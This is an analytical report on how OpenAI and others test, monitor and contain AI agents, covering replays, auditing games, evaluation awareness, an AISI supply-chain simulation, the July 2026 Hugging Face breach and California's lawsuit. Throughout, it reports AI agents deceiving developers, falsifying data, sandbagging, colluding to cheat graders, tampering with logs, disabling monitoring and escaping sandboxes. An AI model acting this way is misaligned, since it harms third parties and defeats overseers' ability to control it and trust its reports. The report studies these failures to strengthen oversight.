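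Observation can reveal behavior that few test writers would have thought of. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent concluded that it should turn off security alerts. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes another agent, which had to list large lakes and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but could not supply the citation, so it put its own answer on the internet and cited that.

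OpenAI admits several limits to this method. Observers see only the tasks that users set and the failures that monitors catch. A rare failure may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. OpenAI's staff use its models for different work from most customers, so its findings from internal use may not apply to them.

### Replaying real work

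OpenAI tries to overcome some of these limits by replaying old work with a new model. To test Astra, it used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and let both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol take the next turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated each model's actions, raising a serious flag for any that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

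That is a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval is about 30% to 70%, so chance is a poor explanation. The type of failure also changed, with flags for credential searches becoming more common. In one replay, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

The monitor's detection rate is a bigger problem than chance. The monitor looked for misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious failures but only 40% of Astra's. The true totals would then be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and nearly all the improvement would disappear. Nobody has shown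 that the detection rates differ this much, but a fall in flags is evidence of better behaviour only if the monitor works equally well on both models.

OpenAI has also checked whether replays predict how a model behaves after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of 11 cases, the replay's estimate was closer to the actual rate after release than the previous model's rate was. This is encouraging, though a method with no advantage would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

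### Agents that search for failures

Some failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary use, or too serious to wait for. OpenAI therefore gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, watch how the model reacts, and adjust their next attempt. According to OpenAI, the auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to cross the boundary of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to recover lost data. In some cases a model made up replacement records without telling the user.

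A search for failures, like a covert test that looks for the weakest point, shows that a failure is possible, not how often it happens in normal use. OpenAI validates what its auditors find and turns the findings into fixed tests that can be used to compare models. It says the method is still maturing and wants to make it a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

If an auditor finds no problems with a model, the model may be sound or the auditor may be poor at finding them. Developers can only tell which if they know how good the auditor is.

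### Models that recognise a test

All three methods become less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the official emissions test, but an AI model can develop this ability without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that its models from o3 onwards reasoned more about how their work would be graded or overseen as capabilities training progressed. Researchers call such reasoning metagaming.

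Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rise in the rate of such remarks from 1% or 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% for an experimental model. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Some models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" that might contain the marking scheme.

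The Astra system card gives rates for several settings:

| Setting | Share of runs with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Original Codex work, several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed Codex work, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed Codex work, GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra with maximum reasoning | 50.6% |

The replays drew far fewer such remarks from Astra than Apollo's invented scenarios did, which supports OpenAI's view that real tasks make better tests. But the rates count only what a model writes, so a model that can tell tests from real use but rarely mentions it would look reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether four models were able to distinguish the two, as well as whether they tended to.

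Apollo's results on Astra show why a good score is weaker evidence when a model may know it is being tested. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified nothing. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below 0.015%. Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model had so often remarked on being tested and Apollo had only three days. The 0.015% limit applies only to behaviour in the test, just as the emissions measured from Volkswagen's cars on rollers applied only to those conditions.

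### Which way awareness distorts the score

Models may behave better when they think someone is watching, and Hobbhahn reports experiments that support this concern. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added awareness. By March 2026, such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

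OpenAI studied how models respond to warnings and found the opposite in models that often reason about being tested. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. A model that sees a warning as part of a puzzle may conclude that the tester wants it to get past the warning, though it might respect the same warning when working for a customer.

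The two findings are compatible if a model adapts its behavior to what the tester seems to want. Such a model will look better than it is in a test that is obviously about safety, and worse than it is in one that seems to be about skill. Testers therefore cannot correct a score with a standard margin for awareness, because they don't know whether to raise or lower it.

The scores were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in production. A customer could reasonably use such a test to choose between two models, but a 19% failure rate in the test does not mean that the chosen model will ignore 19% of warnings at work.

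Disguising tests better would help keep models from recognising them, but this is hard to do. In April 2026, researchers at AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox on their own testing platform. AISI reports that, despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A disguise that fools one model may fail with the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

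### The supply-chain simulation

The most worrying result for Astra came from a test that AISI designed after real incidents. According to AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a July 2026 cyber evaluation that covered 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is slipped into software that other people will later install. Smaller breaches are common in such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes took prohibited or out-of-scope actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 12.6% of tests.

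To test Astra, AISI set up a simulated hacking exercise that was difficult, in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real systems. Astra was supposed to keep working on the assigned target, even if it did not succeed.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly found fault with its code. The system card, published 25 days earlier, gives a count for Astra of 60 in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, and the two figures may come from different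 versions of the test.

AISI also tested instructions that explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra then went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499. An operator can therefore prevent most of this behaviour by writing clear instructions, but the assurance is supposed to cover limits that nobody thought to write down. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to such behaviour, Astra's chain of thought always included reasoning about what was in scope, so the behaviour was not simply an oversight.

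Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted that a human probably hadn't written the reply. Many agents run overnight with no supervisor to answer, and a model then has to treat silence as a refusal. This behaviour therefore matters even if one sees a flaw in the test, since a real supervisor might have said no.

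AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks, so the 29.2% attack rate applies to the model without them, not to the product that OpenAI sells. If the classifiers stopped 95% of these attacks, about 1.5% of runs would still end in one, but nobody has published the share they actually stop. Testing without classifiers is still worthwhile, as SecureBio's biology tests showed. AISI warns that monitoring and sandboxes may also become less reliable as models improve.

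The simulated setting is the more serious limitation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has rightly concluded that the victims don't exist, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a replica of one of its own incidents. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to the real world.

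I don't think the simulation entirely excuses the models. A model that attacks only fake targets is safe if it never mistakes a real target for a fake one. But according to the system card, in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. AISI concludes that it is "possible" Astra could attempt such an attack outside a simulation, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

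AISI's simulation weakens the inference from OpenAI's own results that Astra would behave better than Sol in new situations. In OpenAI's exercise with the off-limits server, Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but in AISI's simulation Astra behaved worse. Skill may partly explain this, because a weaker model could try a supply-chain attack and fail to complete it, but Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity of all kinds at a higher rate. Both tests measure whether a model that is stuck on a hacking problem will attack something it shouldn't. If two tests this similar rank the models in opposite orders, neither can show which model would behave better in a situation that nobody has tried.

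### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A bad test result is most useful when it can change a decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that current protections may not be enough for future models.

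Withholding a finished model from sale is expensive, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously than any description of its procedures. But it doesn't show what a model must achieve to pass them. OpenAI released a successor in November and presented it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may therefore have judged the new model against the behaviour of the last one on sale rather than a fixed failure rate. thezvi objects that equal scores amount to a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

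Outsiders would also need to know what OpenAI changed between the two versions. If its engineers found out why GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope and corrected the cause, the later model's results are good news. If they trained the later model on situations close to the failed tests, that model could pass those tests and still fail elsewhere.

### Testing the auditors

A company that relies on people or AI agents to look for hidden faults needs to know how many they would find. A planted-flaw test measures this. One team builds a flaw into a model, and a second team that doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it.

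In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It learned to give answers these programs would rate highly even when users would not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered the objective. The fourth could only use the model, while the others also had its internal parameters and training data.

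Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that auditors can do so when they have good access. But three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. The result is only weak evidence that access made the difference, because the fourth team, which had less access, may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The test also could not measure false alarms, because the teams had no models without a hidden objective to examine.

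Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models and got a much worse result. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. These two did badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each model's score by at least ten percentage points, to show that the model had an ability it was otherwise not using.

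The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

The team classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three sound models. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the second sandbagger, but their score rose only to two out of five, the same score they would have got by accusing every model without examining any.

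Training was nevertheless the most useful method. After the researchers trained a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question, the model performed at its full ability. But this training sometimes improved other models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a company that wants to know how dangerous a model is, because it can train every model this way before measuring its abilities, without deciding which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure.

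OpenAI planted a flaw more simply, by instructing Astra to sandbag without being noticed. The model evaded monitors designed to detect this. Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks them, unless the testers have also tried training it to do its best. The result doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, although an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring said he was very worried that it does on safety tasks it dislikes.

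### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted-flaw test measures how well auditors find flaws that other people chose to plant. Real failures are unintended, so auditors could detect them at a higher or lower rate.

A planted flaw may be harder or easier to find than a natural one, and Taylor and colleagues describe reasons for both. Their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it first. A model that sandbags to achieve some goal might write its plan in the chain of thought, where an auditor could read it, so in this respect the planted flaw was probably harder to find. But a password is a crude trigger, and a little training removed the habit it controlled. A model that hides an ability to achieve a goal might resist such training or adapt to it, which would make the natural flaw harder to find.

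Another weakness is the narrow range of planted flaws. Both sandbagging models were built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate because they had so few models and only one blue team. The natural failures that developers have reported also differ in kind from the planted ones. For example, the agent that turned off security alerts had misunderstood an instruction about Slack. It had no hidden objective or password, so an auditor looking for deception might have passed it as sound.

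Developers could make the test more realistic by using flaws that arose on their own. When a model misbehaves in a new way, the developer could keep a copy and ask auditors who haven't been told about the incident what, if anything, is wrong with the model. The auditors would also need to examine sound models, so that calling every model flawed would not count as success. After a few dozen cases, the developer would have a detection rate and a false alarm rate for natural flaws. AISI's supply-chain simulation shows that past incidents can supply good test material. However, the detection rate would apply only to flaws that had eventually come to light, and AISI calls the detection of failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

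## OpenAI's claims about containing and monitoring its agents

OpenAI said it tested its agents in isolation and monitored what they did, which a developer can do even when it can't be sure how a model will behave. In July 2026, agents it was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told OpenAI's staff to expect an attack, so the episode tested their precautions more realistically than most planned trials could.

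### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks before July was its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. In it, the company promised not to release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It also promised safeguards during development, but only for models at the "Critical" level, whether or not it planned to release them.

The extra safeguards therefore depended on OpenAI first finding that a model was Critical. The July attack happened during one of the tests OpenAI uses to measure its models' hacking ability. A model could be dangerous enough to need the safeguards before anyone had the test result that would require them.

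OpenAI relied on sandboxes for the tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox that failed. It had also invested heavily in monitoring. Before the attack, it monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Another statement from August says OpenAI focused on these because it considered them the riskiest work.

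The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* later described OpenAI's public assurances in stronger terms, alleging that the company told the public it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". The quoted words are the state's summary. If OpenAI gave people that impression, they could not have guessed that some of its hacking tests had no monitoring for misbehaviour.

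### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it admits that its monitors for misbehaviour were not running on these tests. Measuring full ability is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse, but it doesn't justify leaving out the monitors, since staff can watch a model without changing its score.

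The attack was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The company's technical report, also from August 26, gives the following sequence, according to OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission during training | One team noticed |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
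| July 4 to 6 | Overloaded an internal service they had taken over | Took the service offline and made repairs |
| July 7 | | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | Linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

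The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Soon after finding that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, OpenAI's staff made repairs in July and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

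California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. But in its report, OpenAI says it found out from its own alert on July 19. According to the report, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials the next day among files the agents had left behind. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that an attacker had taken the same credentials.

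OpenAI's version is more detailed, but it hardly makes the company's monitoring look better. The alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither account fully describes what OpenAI knew, because its staff had seen agents misusing OpenAI's systems weeks before Hugging Face saw anything.

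OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been hard to foresee, but its parts were not unusual. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### The outside investigation

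OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour at its offices over a total of six days. Two were from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

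*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the records its graders and monitors use.

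The three investigators had at most 18 working days between them over the six days to study 1,200 agents. They could establish broadly what the agents did, but could not have checked most of the records by hand.

The choice of period matters more than the short time. The investigation focused mostly on July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. It therefore largely left out the warnings in May and June, the decision to let the test continue, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for an explanation of why its staff did not stop the agents earlier. OpenAI said in that report it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

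### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

California is suing OpenAI on two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, and argues on this claim that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs the tests' value to society.

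The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total at most $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than $400,000.

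The state objects in particular to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and that its sandboxes were strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside. The July attack showed that both assurances were false for the tests in question. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was misleading anyone, because a company can honestly believe in a sandbox that later fails. The state's case is stronger for any assurance OpenAI gave after late May, because by then one of its teams had seen agents on the internet. It is stronger still for any given after July 5, when the people in charge of the response knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

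California also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To foresee it, OpenAI's staff needed only to consider in July that agents which had just escaped might escape again. OpenAI can answer that nobody had known about the weaknesses the agents used, but its staff did not need to predict a particular weakness.

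OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be targeting it alone for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) partly supports this, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If several companies have the same problem, OpenAI's internal culture, which California blames, is probably not the whole explanation. But other companies' failures don't show whether OpenAI described its own precautions accurately.

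OpenAI and California also disagree about how open the company has been. OpenAI points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Both could be right, because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, but California wants similar detail about all the other incidents.

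### More than 80 losses of control

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, announcing the suit, called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". That wording goes further than the alleged admission. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

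We can't calculate a failure rate from the 80 losses of control, because nobody has said how many test runs they came from. Eighty in 10,000 runs would be one in 125, while 80 in ten million would be one in 125,000. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the attack, but it hasn't said that the 80 cases came from that review, so a rate based on those runs would be a guess.

The share of incidents that OpenAI detected is also unknown. If it found 80% of them, the true total is about 100, and if it found 20%, the total is about 400. A company that looks harder will find more, so a rising count can reflect better monitoring. For the same reason, OpenAI's agents aren't necessarily harder to control than those of a competitor that reports fewer cases.

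Some incidents can also be much worse than others. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, although hundreds of agents took part, and another of the 80 might be a single agent that opened a web page it should not have. A useful list would give, for each incident, the number of agents involved, the systems they reached, and how long they were outside containment before anyone noticed.

Even if the escape rate is unknown, 80 cases refute any claim that OpenAI's tests were reliably contained. A low rate would not be very reassuring at this scale either, because a company that carries out ten million runs should expect about 80 escapes if one run in 125,000 escapes.

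Outsiders could help estimate how many incidents OpenAI misses. If they independently found ten incidents and OpenAI already knew about six of them, that would suggest OpenAI detects about 60% of incidents, so 80 known cases would imply a total of about 133. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be wide, from 26% to 88%. The estimated rate would probably also be too high, because outsiders and OpenAI's staff are both more likely to notice conspicuous attacks. But the estimate would still be based on evidence, and NPR reports that outside researchers have already found some incidents.

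### The replay of the July attack

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI said it had expanded its monitoring since July. According to the technology news site Diario TI (2026), the company says it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For those models, this closes the most important gap from July, when the monitors were switched off and their detection rate was therefore irrelevant. An outside assessor could check the claim by comparing a list of all these evaluations and training runs with the monitoring records.

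OpenAI also tested how well the monitors would have worked by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July with the current system switched on. In the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports.

The result is good news, because a system that missed even this attack would be nearly useless. But OpenAI knew what the attack looked like before it ran the replay. It said in August that it had used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitor better at catching these types of behaviour. The monitor may also catch unfamiliar attacks, but only a test on new ones can show whether it does.

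The replay would be weak evidence even if OpenAI had changed nothing. By the formula for clean tests, one catch in one trial is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. The large number of agents adds little evidence, because they were sharing methods in a single attack.

It is also unclear from what point OpenAI measured the monitors' speed. According to its technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8, about three days before the first breach of Hugging Face, and another did so late on July 9. An alert "more than 30 hours" before the breach fits the later date better. OpenAI may have a good reason for counting from then, but the monitors look slower if agents had already been on the internet for a day. The replay also starts too late to show whether the monitors would have caught the first unauthorised access in May.

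An early alert also does not prevent an attack by itself. OpenAI's staff received alerts on June 27 and July 5. They let the test continue after the first alert and restarted it within two days of the second. Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop the agents if the people on duty had understood what they were seeing.

OpenAI has since changed its rules to deal with this. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within that time. These rules are process evidence until OpenAI shows how often its staff follow them, particularly when a pause would delay an expensive training run.

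False alarms could weaken that discipline, as they do with smoke alarms. OpenAI concedes that it gets too many false alarms to alert staff around the clock about every kind of work. Replaying one real attack can't measure the false alarm rate, and OpenAI's October description gave no detection rates.

The recorded agents also could not react to the monitors, as live ones might. The Associated Press reports that California cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In October, METR and Redwood Research published an outside check of the monitoring OpenAI had used until late July and found its coverage incomplete. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay.

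A better test would use attacks that the people who built the monitors have not seen. One team could write mock escapes of different kinds and mix them with ordinary work, without telling the monitoring staff when to expect them. If the staff caught all of 59 independent escapes, the result would support a miss rate below 5% for escapes of those kinds. The share of ordinary work they wrongly flagged would give the false alarm rate. OpenAI already tests its monitors with simulated attacks, so it may have much of what it needs to publish such figures.

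### The escape in September

In September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI did not know about the escape in advance and so could not have adjusted the monitors to catch it. The case also tested the whole response, since monitors raised an alert, a person looked at it during the run, and the company stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue. In June, by contrast, the staff on call saw an alert and let the test go on.

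But the same case counts against OpenAI's containment. On August 26 the company had said that it was building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access, but a model escaped the following month. Fast monitoring limits the damage from an escape, although 15 minutes may be too long if an agent already has a target.

The September case also can't show what share of escapes OpenAI's monitors catch. If OpenAI learns about escapes mainly through its monitors, nearly all the escapes it knows about will be ones the monitors caught. An escape the monitors missed might come to light months later, when an outsider complains, or never. OpenAI also chose which case to describe.

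The September case would be easier to judge if OpenAI published, for each of the 80 incidents it reported to California, the time between the loss of control and the first alert, and whether its own monitors or somebody else discovered the incident. Incidents from before July would show how bad the old system was. Later ones would show whether 15 minutes is typical or unusually fast.

### Safety cases for agents

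OpenAI also uses safety cases, the kind of written argument that failed for the Nimrod, and wants to base them partly on what its auditor agents find. In August, after the July attack, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It also required monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

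A safety case for testing agents has to support three claims: that the agents will stay in the sandbox, that staff will find out quickly if they don't, and that someone will then stop them. In July, OpenAI had evidence for the first claim because it had validated the sandbox. It had no working monitors to support the second, and the June alert was evidence against the third.

OpenAI now wants several independent safeguards so that one failure does not lead to an attack. The benefit depends heavily on whether the safeguards are independent. Suppose agents escape in one run out of 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, an undetected escape happens once in 2,000 runs. But a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be better than average at evading the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes by such models, an undetected escape happens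 once in 200 runs. Testers should therefore measure the monitors against the models most likely to escape, because an average over all models would make the combined safeguards look safer than they are.

Whoever signs the safety case also needs to know what the company's staff have seen. OpenAI reports that the leaders who responded to the July 5 alert did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen an agent use the board in late May. A safety case written on July 7, when the tests restarted, could have described the repairs accurately but left out the board. An assessor could look for such gaps by asking the engineers who run the tests what has gone wrong recently, then checking whether their answers appear in the safety case.

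## Outside assessors of AI developers: access, payment and publication

An independent assessor, an outside body that examines a developer's safety claims, could also look for such gaps, but only if OpenAI gives it access. How much its verdict is worth depends on what it may see, who pays it and what it may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public account.

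Over the summer OpenAI gave outsiders more access but kept control of the results. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could study internal code and question some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises. They found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has patched in its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could not disclose what it had removed.

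Secret redactions do more damage than open ones, because readers can't allow for missing information if they don't know it is missing. METR had better terms for an earlier exercise on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could say that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

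### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched a pledge by Anthropic and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, the day California sued OpenAI, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of OpenAI's models, according to the company's announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes. Each assessor gets what it and OpenAI agree it needs for its task.

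Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims it will assess from the announcement: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

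These claims need different kinds of evidence. Outcome tests can support the claim about strong tests, within the limits of any clean result. The claim about internal use depends on the incident record, which leaves out any attempt OpenAI did not detect. The claim about training is about what caused the behaviour, so Apollo Research needs training data and earlier versions of the model to check it. Apollo had already argued that tests of a finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

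METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey including internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

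Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because such a model carried out most of the July attack. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

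Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, so that engineers can find and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed to show the public whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

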